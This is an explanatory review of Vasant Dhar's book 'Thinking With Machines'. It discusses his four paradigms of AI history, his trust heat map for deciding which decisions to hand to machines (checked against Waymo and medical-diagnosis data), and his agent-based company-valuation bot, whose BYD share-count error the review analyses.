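# Vasant Dhar's "Thinking With Machines: The Brave New World of AI"

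## What is the book, and how does it tell the history of AI?

*Thinking With Machines: The Brave New World of AI* is a book for general readers by Vasant Dhar, a professor at New York University (NYU) who has worked in artificial intelligence since 1979. It combines a history of the field with a memoir, then discusses which decisions people should hand to machines and how governments should regulate AI. Wiley released it in the United States on November 18, 2025, with a foreword by Scott Galloway, a podcast host and NYU colleague of Dhar's. The Business Wire press release, *AI Pioneer Vasant Dhar Releases Groundbreaking New Book*, promotes it mainly as a framework for deciding when to trust AI.

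In the preface, Dhar traces the book to his 2018 TEDx talk, "When Should We Trust Machines?". He signed with an agent and wrote a 50-page proposal for a book on "AI for the Masses", but put it off when COVID arrived and started a podcast, *Brave New World*. The finished book draws on those podcast conversations. Its preface addresses general readers, people who already follow the debates about AI, researchers who entered the field in the last 10 to 15 years and may not know what came before them, and policy makers, for whom Dhar expects the consequences to be especially deep. On Gerry Baker's *Wall Street Journal* podcast, he added students, parents and "grandma".

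*Thinking with Machines* has eleven chapters. Judging by its contents page, the first eight cover the history of AI, from "reasoning machines" to a bot that values companies, and the last three cover truth, trust and governance.

Dhar uses his own career as evidence in the book. He studied AI at the University of Pittsburgh, where it was applied to medicine, and finished his doctorate in 1984. By then he was already teaching at NYU's Stern School of Business, where Dhar's curriculum vitae (2021) lists an unbroken appointment from September 1983. The school's page for *Thinking With Machines* calls him the first person to teach AI there. In the 1990s he took machine learning to Wall Street. According to MarketWatch's *My Interview with AI Expert, Author, and Professor Vasant Dhar*, he worked on consumer data at the market-research company ACNielsen, moved to the bank Morgan Stanley in 1994,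 and started his own machine-driven hedge fund, SCT Capital, in 1998.

### Four paradigms

The book's introduction is titled "The Paradigm Shifts in AI". *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (Dhar, 2023) sets out the scheme in detail. "Paradigm" is the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's term for the shared theories and methods that guide a science for a time. In Kuhn's account, a scientific community moves to a new paradigm after problems accumulate that the old one cannot solve. Dhar relies particularly on Kuhn's idea of an exemplar, a model solution that researchers copy when they meet a new problem, as physicists once copied Newton's laws of motion.

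Dhar counts four paradigms. The first five columns below follow the paper's summary table, where a plus sign means "in addition to the row above". The last column summarizes the main obstacle for each paradigm, based on the paper's text.

| Paradigm | Source of knowledge | Exemplar | What the machine does | Curation of data | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | Humans | Rules | Follows | High | Extracting knowledge from experts |
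| Machine learning | + Databases | Rules, networks | + Discovers relationships | Medium | Preparing features by hand |
| Deep learning | + Sensory data | Deep neural networks | + Senses relationships | Low | Opaque, and tied to one task |
| General intelligence | + Everything | Pre-trained deep neural networks | + Understands the world | Minimal | Opacity, and so trust |

**Expert systems** dominated from the 1960s to the late 1980s. A "knowledge engineer" questioned a specialist and wrote down the answers as IF/THEN rules, and a separate program, the inference engine, chose which rules to apply to a case. The paper's example is a rule linking excess bilirubin, a pigment in the blood, to pallor. (This is medically loose, since excess bilirubin is better known for turning the skin yellow.) When a patient is pale, the program records the pallor in its short-term memory, finds a stored rule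 that mentions it, and proposes excess bilirubin as the cause. The rule runs from cause to symptom, but the program reasons from symptom to cause, so it has to weigh several possible causes of pallor. Plain IF/THEN rules make this difficult because they express uncertainty badly.

Dhar came to the field through one of these programs, Internist, which Harry Pople and the physician Jack Myers built at Pittsburgh to diagnose diseases in internal medicine. It used causal graphs and hierarchies that related diseases to symptoms. Dhar told The Motley Fool (2026) that he watched it draw information out of an expert and arrive at the correct diagnosis, and decided that this was what he wanted to do with his life. Internist could also explain why it was asking a question if the user wanted to know, and the book's first chapter is called "Why Are You Asking Me That Question?".

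A program like Internist can answer questions about its reasoning because its knowledge is stored in separate, readable pieces. It lists the diseases under consideration and the symptoms that would distinguish them. Later systems lack this readable structure, and Dhar attributes today's problem of trusting AI largely to its loss.

The labor of writing the rules stopped expert systems. Experts and engineers could spend years, even decades, working together. Rules that made sense alone also produced strange results when combined with many others, so the systems became more brittle as they grew. Common sense was the hardest knowledge to put into rules. For example, a rule about pallor works only if the patient is not an actor in stage makeup. No physician would think to mention this, and such exceptions are endless.

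The Cyc project, led by Doug Lenat at the MCC laboratory in Austin, Texas, tried to give a machine common sense by writing down everyday knowledge by hand. Dhar, who spent several months at the laboratory, told Baker that Cyc was "a colossal flop". The paper uses milder language and explains that too much of what people know is tacit and comes to mind only when the context calls for it. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, reaches much the same verdict on Cyc in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (2025).

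**Machine learning** took over in the late 1980s and 1990s, as companies and hospitals accumulated large databases and machines began finding the rules in the data. To predict pneumonia, a researcher collects the records of patients with and without the disease and chooses the features that might matter. An algorithm then searches for the relationship between features and outcome that minimizes the total prediction error, which is measured by a loss function. A relationship now counted as knowledge if it predicted accurately, whether or not anyone could explain it. Dhar connects this to the philosopher Karl Popper, who valued theories whose bold predictions could turn out false.

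The new obstacle was that people had to supply the features. The algorithm could not look at an MRI scan, so somebody had to look at it first and enter "inflammation" or "large spots on the liver", and reduce the physician's notes to similar terms.

**Deep learning** removed most of that work. A deep neural network passes raw input through many layers of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths, or weights, of the connections. In a vision system, the early layers come to respond to lines, curves and colors, and later layers combine these into windows, doors and street signs, without anyone specifying the features. But what the network learns is "smeared across the weights", in the paper's phrase, so there is no single place to look for the reason behind an answer. Each system was also still built for one job. A model trained on one hospital's pneumonia cases might fail at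 a nearby hospital.

Dhar calls the current paradigm **general intelligence**. He means that one system knows something about everything and combines expertise with common sense, so it connects what it has learned about pneumonia to other diseases and places. The term does not imply superhuman ability. The paradigm's typical product is the large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, which is trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers usually add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), further training that uses people's ratings of a model's answers to steer it towards acceptable ones. Dhar warns that these guardrails do not always work as intended.

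### Patterns before reasons

The title of the second chapter, "Patterns Emerge Before Reasons for Them Become Apparent", is Dhar's conjecture about what changed when machines began to search data for themselves. Scientists traditionally start with a hypothesis and look for data to test it, whereas a learning algorithm generates and tests thousands of hypotheses and keeps those that predict well. People then have to work out why those hypotheses hold.

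Dhar told MarketWatch that he had seen machine learning succeed at identifying and predicting consumers' buying patterns at ACNielsen, and that he took the same tools to trading. The podcast The MOST Important Thing describes a 1994 experiment with Wall Street traders that found predictive patterns, and machines that found trading signals before researchers knew why they worked. Wall Street was then full of physicists, who liked physical models, and economists, who liked linear ones. Machine learning suited neither group and met with suspicion. By Dhar's account, the tools substantially improved the results of the trading group he worked with.

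The conjecture is a plausible description of how such discoveries happen, but it is riskier as advice because some patterns have no reason behind them. Suppose a program searches a store's receipts for types of household that favor a particular day. With 100 types of household and seven days of the week, it checks 700 combinations. If it flags any result that chance would produce one time in twenty, it will flag about 35 combinations even when the data contain no pattern. One of these false patterns might be that retired couples favor Thursdays.

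The standard protection is to test the pattern on data the program has not seen, as the Popperian criterion also requires. This works better for shopping than for markets. A retailer can check next month's receipts, but a trader who has found a pattern in ten years of prices may have to wait so long for enough new data that the market has changed. So the reason for a pattern still matters, even when it is found after the pattern. Suppose the Thursday pattern is real, and the couples come for a weekly discount. Someone who knows the reason can predict that the couples will stop coming on Thursdays if the store moves the discount to Tuesday, which the pattern alone would not show.

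### Why next-word prediction worked

Researchers had tried and failed for forty years to give machines common sense, and then it appeared in systems that nobody had designed to have it. Dhar told Baker this was "pure serendipity". Google wanted to complete people's sentences in Gmail. The task happened to be hard, and the internet happened to hold enough text for a machine to learn it. To complete sentences fluently, the machine had to learn a great deal about how the world works.

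The 2023 paper illustrates this argument with two sentences about a chicken that stayed on its side of the road, one ending "because it was wet" and the other "because it was tired". Grammar does not determine what "it" refers to, but a reader knows that roads get wet and do not get tired. A program will predict the next words better if it has somehow learned this too, along with millions of other small facts that no engineer would have thought to write down. The transformer, the architecture behind these models, helps by estimating how strongly each item in a passage depends on every other, which is how it links "it" to the road in one sentence and the chicken in the other. The computation needed for these pairwise comparisons rises steeply with the length of the passage.

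The model learns from medical textbooks in the same way it learns from gossip, since both are text, which is why Dhar says that the boundary between expertise and common sense has dissolved. Nothing in the training task rewards truth as such, a problem to which the book devotes a chapter.

In his 2023 paper, Dhar credits the researcher Samuel Bowman with the idea that the task was at a lucky level of difficulty, and calls it a conjecture, which seems a fair description. The Gmail story has weaker support. Haigh points out that statistical models were already choosing the next word in a sequence in the 1980s. And when MarketWatch asked Dhar about the turning point, he told a different story, in which machine translation became good around 2015 and 2016 and Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017. The two accounts can perhaps be reconciled, but luck plays a much smaller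 part in the second. How much the method achieved does look lucky, because people had good practical reasons to predict words and few of them expected common sense to result.

### How well the scheme fits

The four paradigms work well for teaching because each one addresses a problem with the one before, and a newcomer can remember them. But they are one practitioner's account of the history, which is tidy partly because of what Dhar leaves out.

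The clearest case is neural networks, which the scheme presents as the exemplar of the third paradigm although they existed throughout. In a revised version of the paper for *Communications of the ACM*, Dhar (2024) notes that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts connected idealized neurons with logic before digital computers existed; their paper appeared in 1943. His references also include Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 work on the perceptron, an early neural network, and a 1959 study by Arthur Samuel with "machine learning" in its title. All of this work predates expert systems, which the scheme places first. Dhar assigns no paradigm to the game-playing programs of the 1950s and 1960s because he classes them as work on well-specified search problems. He also wrongly says in the revised paper that the economist Herbert Simon coined the term "artificial intelligence", which historians credit to John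 McCarthy.

The last shift, from deep learning to general intelligence, doesn't fit Dhar's own definition well. If exemplars distinguish paradigms, these two have nearly the same one, as Dhar says in the paper. The difference is that the later networks are trained once, on almost everything, and then put to many uses. That is a huge practical change, but it is less clearly a change of paradigm in Kuhn's sense, particularly since deep learning's worst problem, its opacity, remains.

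Haigh divides the same history between the symbolic AI of the twentieth century, which was mostly academic, funded by governments and built on rules that people wrote, and the statistical AI of the twenty-first, which is mostly commercial, funded by investors and trains itself on large amounts of data. He also argues that the people who built modern neural networks mostly called their work machine learning, and returned to the name "artificial intelligence" only once it was useful as a brand. If he is right, Dhar's story of researchers in one field changing their minds is partly a story of rival communities becoming prominent at different times. Kuhn's model fits that less well, since it describes a single community replacing its own assumptions.

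Haigh remarks in the lecture slides *Engines of Logic to Engines of Bullshit?* that talk of paradigm shifts has been out of fashion among historians of science since the 1980s. But the computer scientist Nello Cristianini, in *On the Current Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence*, applies Kuhn to the rise of machine learning as Dhar does. Cristianini also checks the idea against the contents of the field's longest-running conference series, while Dhar offers no evidence of that kind.

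Dhar seems to have recognized some of these difficulties, because his 2024 revision is softer and easier to defend. In 2023 he wrote that the current paradigm would "undoubtedly give way" to a better one. A year later he wrote that it would "accommodate others", and that old paradigms could coexist with new ones, as Newton's physics does with quantum mechanics.

In 2023 Dhar reported that ChatGPT failed a well-known kind of pronoun puzzle. When told that the trophy wouldn't fit into the suitcase because it was too small, ChatGPT took "it" to mean the trophy rather than the suitcase. Dhar used this to show that machines still lacked common sense. In the revised paper, he reports that newer versions of ChatGPT get the puzzle right, so it no longer shows a limit of AI.

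A right answer to a famous puzzle is weak evidence of common sense, since the puzzle may have been in the model's training data. Haigh tried to get around this with the Monty Hall problem, a brainteaser about whether to switch doors on a game show. ChatGPT explained the classic version perfectly. He then changed a word or two to make six versions in which switching gains nothing, including one where the host has already opened a door and revealed the car. ChatGPT recommended switching every time. Its makers have long since replaced the model he tested, but altering the puzzle made it a better test, and the same would have been true of the trophy and suitcase puzzle.

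## When does Dhar think a decision should be handed to a machine?

Dhar's test for trusting machines began as a puzzle about his own behavior. He let programs trade with his money even though they were wrong almost half the time, but he hesitated to trust a program with his health or let a driverless car drive him, even though the car is rarely wrong. He told Baker that the difference is how much harm a mistake can do. A losing trade costs him a little money, which his many other trades can offset, whereas a missed cancer or a crash can kill him.

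Dhar set out the argument in a May 2016 *Harvard Business Review* article, *When to Trust Robots with Decisions, and When Not To*. In his 2018 talk, *When Should We Trust Machines?*, he presented it as a "trust matrix" and applied it to investing, sports, driverless cars and social media. In the book, which covers trust in chapter 10, the chart becomes a "trust heat map".

### The heat map and the frontier

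The map's horizontal axis is predictability, or how often a machine can be right on a given kind of problem. The vertical axis is the cost of error, or the harm done when a single decision is wrong. According to Acronym's *BTS*, a newsletter issue about the book, trusting an algorithm means judging that its errors are either rare enough for their harm to be tolerable or minor enough for a high error rate not to matter.

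The 2016 article puts a coin toss at the far left because nobody can predict it better than chance. Long-term investing is close to it, followed by short-term and high-frequency trading, then credit card fraud detection and spam filtering. Driverless cars are near the right because the physics of driving is well understood. The cars are also high on the map, while spam filters are low because a stray advertisement in the inbox does little damage.

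The automation frontier is a line across the map that separates the decisions machines can take, below it, from those people should keep, above it. The line slopes upward from left to right, meaning that decisions with more serious errors require higher predictability. In 2016 Dhar placed high-frequency trading and online advertising below the line. He placed diabetes prediction above it, because a missed case can lead to the loss of a limb and a false alarm can lead to needless tests or drugs.

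Dhar's article gives no formula for the line, but arithmetic can produce something like it. Suppose a person will tolerate an average loss of one dollar per decision. If each error costs $10, the machine has to be right 90% of the time. If each error costs $1,000, it has to be right 99.9% of the time, and at $1 million, 99.9999%. On Dhar's axes, these points form a curve that rises more steeply towards the right. The article shows a curved frontier of this kind beside a straight one, and Dhar calls the curved one more stringent.

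Dhar gave Baker figures for three tasks:

| Task | How often the machine is right | What an error costs | Who decides, on Dhar's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | About 50 to 54% | A little money | The machine |
| Medical diagnosis | 75 to 80% | A missed or mistaken disease | A physician, increasingly with AI |
| Driving | 99.999999% | Possibly a death | People, for now |

These figures are illustrations from a conversation, not measurements. The trading figure counts trades, but the driving figure has no stated unit. Dhar explained the driving figure by saying that a machine can tell a cup from a tree or a lane, which concerns recognizing objects, not finishing journeys safely.

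Raw accuracy can also mislead. If a disease affects one person in a hundred, a program that labels everyone healthy is right 99% of the time but useless. The 2016 article avoids this problem by defining predictability as how much better than random a system performs. That definition is better, though harder to express as a percentage in conversation.

### How tasks move

More data and better algorithms can move a task to the right on the map. Dhar suggested in 2016 that genomic and other personal data might do this for diabetes. He told Baker about a gap in medical data that he has encountered as a patient. His level of PSA, a blood marker used to screen for prostate cancer, is high, and two experienced urologists could not explain why. He would like a physician to be able to tell him how thousands of patients with the same PSA history fared. He thinks physicians rarely can, because nobody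 systematically tracks how patients fare.

Changes in law and public attitudes can move a task up or down. In the 2016 article, heavier regulation moves a task up by raising the cost of error, and lighter regulation or reduced liability moves it down. Dhar suggests that laws limiting the liability of driverless cars could help insurance markets form, which would lower the cost of error and bring driving closer to the tasks that can be handed to a machine.

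A problem with this part of the scheme is that the vertical axis sometimes measures harm and sometimes measures what the decision-maker pays. If a legislature caps what a carmaker must pay for a crash, the company pays less, but the crash injures a pedestrian just as badly. A task can therefore "cross the frontier" because the decision-maker pays less, without becoming any safer.

### How a small edge adds up

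The trading half of the puzzle depends on what Dhar calls an edge, a small advantage over chance that adds up over many repetitions. His favorite example comes from Roger Federer's 2024 commencement speech at Dartmouth College. Federer said he had won almost 80% of his 1,526 singles matches but only 54% of the points (Dartmouth, 2024).

The scoring system of tennis accounts for most of the gap. A player who has a 54% chance of winning each point, regardless of who serves or what happened on earlier points, wins about 60% of games, 76% of sets and 86% of best-of-three matches. (This calculation and those that follow are illustrative and do not come from Dhar.) Federer's record is a little lower, probably in part because his 54% is an average across easy and hard opponents.

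Dhar also cites Boris Becker, who won almost 80% of his matches with about 52% of the points. A player with a steady 52% chance of winning each point would win only about 70% of best-of-three matches. Dhar attributes the difference to Becker being unusually good at the points that mattered most, such as those in tiebreaks, which is a different skill from having the same edge on every point.

Suppose each trade wins or loses one dollar, trades are independent and trading is free. A program that wins 51% of the time makes two cents per trade on average. After *n* trades, its expected profit is 0.02*n* dollars, and the standard deviation, the typical size of random swings around that profit, is about √*n* dollars. Because the expected profit grows faster than the swings, the more the program trades in a day, the less likely it is to end the day with a loss.

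A month has about 21 trading days. To have only one losing day a month, the program needs an expected daily profit of about 1.67 standard deviations. Setting 0.02√*n* equal to 1.67 gives roughly 7,000 trades a day. At a 52% win rate the edge doubles, so the program needs a quarter as many trades, about 1,700. At 54% it needs about 430.

These profits depend on trading costs and on the relative size of wins and losses. A cost of two cents per trade would wipe out the 51% program's profit. Dhar told The Motley Fool that the wins and losses have to be of equal size. A program that gains a dollar on 54% of its trades and loses two dollars on the rest will go broke.

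The same arithmetic explains why Dhar long thought machines suited fast trading but not slow investing. He took this position in NYU Stern's *Should You Trust Your Money to a Robot?* (2015), a discussion with Galloway. It takes roughly 7,000 trades to distinguish a program that is right 51% of the time from a coin toss with the usual 95% confidence. A high-frequency trader can make that many in a day, while an investor who makes 20 decisions a year would need about 340 years.

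### When errors are unknown or shared

To place a task on the heat map, you have to know the machine's error rate, and that rate has to be stable. Traders get constant feedback, but a changing market can erase their edge. In driving, the worst errors are rare, so evidence about them accumulates slowly. The United States has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. A fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was lower.

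Dhar described a version of this difficulty in 2016, when he wrote that the biggest challenge might be "edge cases", situations that a machine encounters for the first time. People apply common sense to bizarre situations, but nobody can be sure what the machine has learned or how it will act, and the result could be much worse than an ordinary mistake. The framework can account for this uncertainty if the user marks a task on the map as an area instead of a point, and hands it over only when the whole area lies below the frontier. This rule is sensible but demanding, because the area shrinks only with experience, and the machine gets experience by doing the task.

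Errors can also occur together, and a correlation too small to notice between any two trades can undo most of the benefit of repetition. Suppose the outcomes of any two of the 51% program's 7,000 daily trades had a correlation of just 0.001, perhaps because they all depend slightly on the same interest rate. The program would then have about six losing days a month instead of one, and making more trades would barely help.

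Outside finance, many users often depend on the same software. In *Machines Make Mistakes*, Dhar discussed the crashes of a Lion Air and an Ethiopian Airlines jet, in which early evidence pointed to the same automated anti-stall feature. A fleet of driverless cars has a similar weakness, since a flaw in the program may exist in every car. Such a flaw can also be hard to correct. In *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles*, Hawkins (2026) notes that a software fix sometimes did not resolve the problem.

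Dhar's framework can account for shared errors if the cost of error includes everything that fails together. A flaw that affects a thousand cars then counts as one mistake with a very high cost of error, which moves the task up the map and is a reason to introduce new software gradually. But a good correction can also reach every car in the fleet, whereas human drivers mostly have to learn from their own near misses.

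### Whose cost, and compared with whom?

When Dhar trades with his own money, he chooses the risk and bears the loss, whereas a pedestrian hit by a driverless car never chose the risk. The 2016 article is weakest on this point when it discusses fighter drones. Dhar acknowledges that a drone might bomb a hospital by mistake, but adds that war allows "more tolerance for errors than on suburban roadways" and that drones spare pilots from danger. The side that sends the drone may tolerate such errors, but the people in the hospital would presumably place the task much higher on the map.

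The obvious fix is to count harm to everyone affected, whoever pays for it. The article allows this, since harm can be measured in money or "other utility units". But it doesn't explain how to add up the losses of people who disagree, and some of those losses come from the machine working properly. Behram Wali's research at UC San Diego found that Americans' willingness to accept driverless cars is linked to their fears of job loss and income inequality. A map of errors leaves out these fears, because a driverless car can put a taxi driver out of work without making a mistake.

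A harder problem is that Dhar's frontier tests whether a machine is good enough without accounting for the errors of the person who would otherwise make the decision. According to the 2016 article, for example, people are typically no better than random at long-term investing, yet a rule that keeps unpredictable decisions away from machines leaves it to them.

Suppose instead that the decision should go to whichever of the human or the machine causes less expected harm, which is the error rate multiplied by the harm an error does. If a mistaken diagnosis does the same damage whether a physician or a program makes it, the choice depends only on their error rates, and the vertical axis of the heat map no longer affects it.

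This seems to be the most serious objection to the framework as Dhar presents it, although the cost of error still matters. Machine errors may be worse than human ones, as Dhar says of edge cases, or more likely to occur all at once. Where the error rates are uncertain, a high cost is a good reason to ask for more evidence before switching. On this reading, the frontier shows how much evidence is needed before a machine takes over a task, not that people should keep a dangerous task they perform worse than the machine.

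People often fail to make the comparison. Berkeley Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti, whose work appears in the Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future*, warn that refusing algorithms that outperform humans can have "an enormous cost". Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes a neurosurgeon who argues for driverless cars by analogy with clinical trials, which researchers stop early when a treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical. The record of human drivers in that argument is more than 39,000 American road deaths in a year. Schneier is suspicious of the article's enthusiasm and says it sounds as if Waymo had paid for it.

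### Driverless cars in 2026

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has the most useful record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 270 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. Waymo calculates that they were in 82% fewer crashes causing injury, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death, than human drivers would have been over the same distance. Both figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

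According to Waymo's safety hub, its cars had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles up to March 2026, compared with 3.91 for human drivers. If each mile counts as one decision, the cars avoided an injury crash 99.99993% of the time and people did so 99.9996% of the time. Both percentages look nearly perfect, even though people had injury crashes at more than five times the rate, so a percentage like the one Dhar gave Baker is of little use for judging driving.

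Waymo has an interest in these results, and some of its choices affect them. It raises the human injury figures to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 73%. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo crashed less often than people, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06, over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The result may not hold everywhere, since Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as the exception.

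Raw counts can give the opposite impression. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet grew, but that the crash rate per mile fell and most crashes were minor.

The evidence is weaker for the worst outcomes. The 94% reduction in serious crashes reported on the safety hub is based on about three crashes, when about 50 would be expected at the human rate. That difference is convincing, but deaths are even rarer, and the fleet has only just driven far enough for a meaningful comparison of death rates. The comparison also excludes freeways, and the cities have no significant snow. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

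Waymo compares its cars with everyone who drives in the same areas, including people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. This is the right comparison for a city deciding whether robotaxis make its streets safer. A sober, careful driver deciding whether to take one needs a different comparison, as does someone choosing between a robotaxi and a taxi. Waymo says no public data of the same quality exist for professional drivers, and that estimating the mileage of attentive drivers is very difficult.

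The evidence is strong enough to put robotaxi rides on the machine's side of the frontier when they take place on mapped city streets in mild weather. It is not strong enough for driving in general or for another company's cars. Dhar was more cautious in the book in late 2025. Acronym quotes his suggestion that 2025 may prove to be the turning point for driverless cars, which now looks like a good guess.

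### Medical diagnosis in 2026

Microsoft AI published a study of medical diagnosis in *Science* in October 2026 and described it in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

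The machine's accuracy in the study is close to the 75 to 80% Dhar gave when speaking, but the study also measured physicians, who did much worse. The machine still makes an error in every five or six cases, with lives at stake, so anyone who asks only whether it is good enough will keep diagnosis above the frontier. Comparing it with a generalist working through the same case would lead them to hand over much of the diagnosis.

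Neither conclusion follows directly for a hospital. A simulated patient cannot die while the system waits for a test result. Very hard cases usually go to specialists, so the alternative to the machine is not always a generalist. And a score for correct diagnoses counts all wrong answers equally, although mistaking one mild infection for another matters far less than missing a heart attack.

The study does support a smaller step, in which the system proposes a diagnosis and a physician checks it. A wrong suggestion does less harm than a wrong treatment if the physician catches it, so this task sits lower on the map than unsupervised diagnosis, and there is a good case that it is already across the frontier. Dhar expects something similar. He told Baker that patients may still want a human touch, but that their physicians will have to use AI. Before the system could diagnose and treat patients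 alone, trials on real patients would need to record which errors it makes and how much harm they do.

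## What does it take to reason well alongside a machine?

A physician who checks a machine's diagnoses must recognize the wrong ones to protect patients, but a language model's errors can be hard to spot. Dhar told Baker that developers design these models to make sense, not to be truthful. A false sentence can follow from the words before it as naturally as a true one. Truth is "an afterthought", left largely to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which improves the answers but cannot guarantee that any given answer is true.

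Dhar considers "hallucination" a misnomer for a model's false statements, because the model makes everything up. It generates true sentences the same way it generates false ones, so an answer's confident tone and clear organization are poor evidence that it is correct.

"Afterthought" is a little too strong. A model cannot predict chemistry textbooks well without getting a good deal of chemistry right, and developers now connect models to search engines and databases that supply facts. But those sources can also be wrong. Dhar asked Baker to suppose that credible scientists began calling the moon landings a hoax, and wondered how far the models' answers would shift to match.

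Dhar calls the human side of the work "sense-making". He told Baker that until now people have made sense of the predictions that machines produce. This means asking a good question, judging the answer, and noticing when to push the machine in another direction. Dhar doesn't expect people to keep doing all of this themselves, and he says the book considers using AI to make sense of opaque government institutions. His most detailed attempt to give some of this work to a machine is a bot that values companies.

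### The Damodaran bot

Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at NYU Stern, publishes his valuations, spreadsheets and reasoning for anyone to use. Dhar told The Motley Fool that he and Damodaran discussed building a Damodaran bot in 2015 but concluded that it would be too hard. They tried again after ChatGPT appeared. *DBOT* (Dhar and Sedoc, 2025) describes the result, which Dhar built with João Sedoc, an NYU colleague who specializes in language models.

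They first considered whether ChatGPT could do the job unaided. In early November 2024 they asked it for a yes or no on buying the S&P 500, Microsoft, Google, the Chinese carmaker BYD and the chipmaker Nvidia, with a one-year horizon. It answered yes to all except Nvidia. Minutes later they asked again without requiring a yes or no, and ChatGPT listed only pros and cons. When they pressed for a verdict, it reversed its answers on Nvidia and BYD.

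A human analyst might also waver on a close call. But to back-test a system, which means running it on historical data to see how it would have performed, an investor needs its answers to depend on the company and not on how the question is worded.

Dhar and Sedoc then fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on Damodaran's blog. It learned his writing style but not how he values companies. "Deep research" tools, which plan a search and summarize what they find, did better, but they mostly blended other people's valuations and treated the company's finances superficially.

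What worked better was to split the job among agents, which are language models with separate instructions and tools:

| Agent | Task |
|---|---|
| Supervisor | Decides which agent to call and when to stop |
| Valuation | Fills in Damodaran's spreadsheet from financial databases |
| Consensus and comparables | Collect analysts' estimates and find similar companies |
| Sensitivity | Changes the assumptions and records how the value moves |
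| News | Picks out news that bears on the value |
| Plotting and report writing | Draw the charts, write the text and criticize the draft |

The supervisor first calls the analytical agents in a fixed order. It then compares the bot's estimate with the market price, chooses whichever agent seems most likely to explain the difference, and repeats this until the estimate settles. A valuation takes a few minutes, so the bot could cover the whole S&P 500 in a day.

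The spreadsheet does the arithmetic. A company is worth the cash it will generate, with later cash counting for less:

$$V=\sum_{t=1}^{10}\frac{\text{FCF}_t}{(1+r)^t}+\frac{\text{TV}}{(1+r)^{10}}$$

Here FCF is free cash flow (operating profit after tax, minus what the company reinvests), *r* is the cost of capital (which can change over time in the actual spreadsheet), and TV is the value of everything after year ten. The result depends mainly on four assumptions: sales growth, operating margin, cost of capital, and the sales each unit of new investment brings in.

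### What the BYD report got wrong

On November 4, 2024, the bot valued BYD at $420 a share against a market price of $253.60, which made the stock a clear buy. The scenarios in its report ranged from $417 to $468. Damodaran called the work "for the most part, well done", but thought half the length would have been enough.

The bot's report on BYD appears to contain a serious error, though Dhar and Sedoc write that they found none. The bot divided a total equity value of about 462 billion by 1.098 billion shares, which is only the number listed in Hong Kong. Roughly another 1.8 billion were listed in Shenzhen, and their owners have the same claim on the company. Dividing by all 2.9 billion gives about 159 a share, so BYD would have been overvalued by the same analysis. The currency is also wrong, since the sums carry dollar signs but the revenue matches BYD's revenue in yuan. Dhar and Sedoc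 point out that BYD's shares rose after the report, but that doesn't make the calculation correct.

The range of scenarios is also suspiciously narrow. Raising the operating margin from 6% to 8% increases operating profit by a third on the same sales, but in the bot's table it adds only about 6% to the value. The most likely explanation is that the bot changed the margin for only the first few years. Almost 90% of its estimate for BYD's operations comes from the period after year ten, so the range is a poor measure of the real uncertainty.

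These mistakes support Dhar's warning better than anything he says about hallucination. The bot took its inputs from databases, used a respected method and included an agent to criticize the draft. The report made sense, and only a reader who knew how BYD's shares are divided could have seen that its conclusion was wrong. Dhar and Sedoc also found that the bot could write convincing bullish and bearish stories around the same numbers, so readers still need to check the numbers even when the story is persuasive.

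### Framing questions

When Dhar and Sedoc pressed Damodaran on what the analysis lacked, he raised three questions. The first was whether the move to electric cars would go as smoothly as forecasters predict. He expected hybrids to make a comeback, which would slow BYD's growth. The second was where the Chinese government fit into the story. The third was whether the market would split, with BYD selling to the masses and Tesla to wealthier buyers, which would hold down BYD's margins.

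Dhar and Sedoc call these framing questions, because the answers determine how the rest of the analysis is set up. Damodaran began his 2023 valuation of Nvidia with another, asking whether AI is an incremental or a disruptive technology. An incremental technology tends to create a smaller market with fairly predictable margins, while a disruptive one can create a huge market, but nobody knows how large, and most of the companies that pursue it fail. He then had to decide whether Nvidia would be among the few winners, and thought it would.

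The bot could not produce comparable questions on its own. Damodaran says his students struggle with them too. Dhar and Sedoc attribute Damodaran's skill to tacit knowledge, built over decades of valuing companies and tracking his mistakes.

It is less clear which part of the skill the bot lacked. An earlier version of its BYD report mentioned the Chinese government but never explained how it might help or obstruct the company. Listing broad questions about BYD is fairly easy, but it is harder to identify the few that would change the valuation and then work out how they affect the numbers.

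### How good is the bot?

The published evidence is very limited. Dhar and Sedoc present only one report in full, and the man the bot imitates judged it. They say the bot's stability makes back-testing possible, but they report no back-test. Back-testing would be harder than they suggest, because if a language model is trained on text from 2024, its training data already covers how Nvidia did in 2023.

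In *The AI Bogeyman is coming*, Damodaran recalls that Dhar called in the spring of 2024 to propose testing the bot against the best students in his class. His slides give no result.

A later case is hard to interpret. Dhar told MarketWatch that the bot valued SpaceX at roughly $600 billion, while Damodaran valued it at around $1.2 trillion. The company had gone public at $1.77 trillion. The bot's estimate was low because it treated SpaceX's AI business as too uncertain, and Dhar presents this as the bot challenging assumptions that Damodaran had accepted. He may be right, but he built the bot to value companies as Damodaran does, and by that standard an estimate of half Damodaran's figure is a miss. Early market prices don't support either estimate. NowPrice's *Damodaran* item puts SpaceX's market value at about $2.7 trillion, roughly twice Damodaran's figure.

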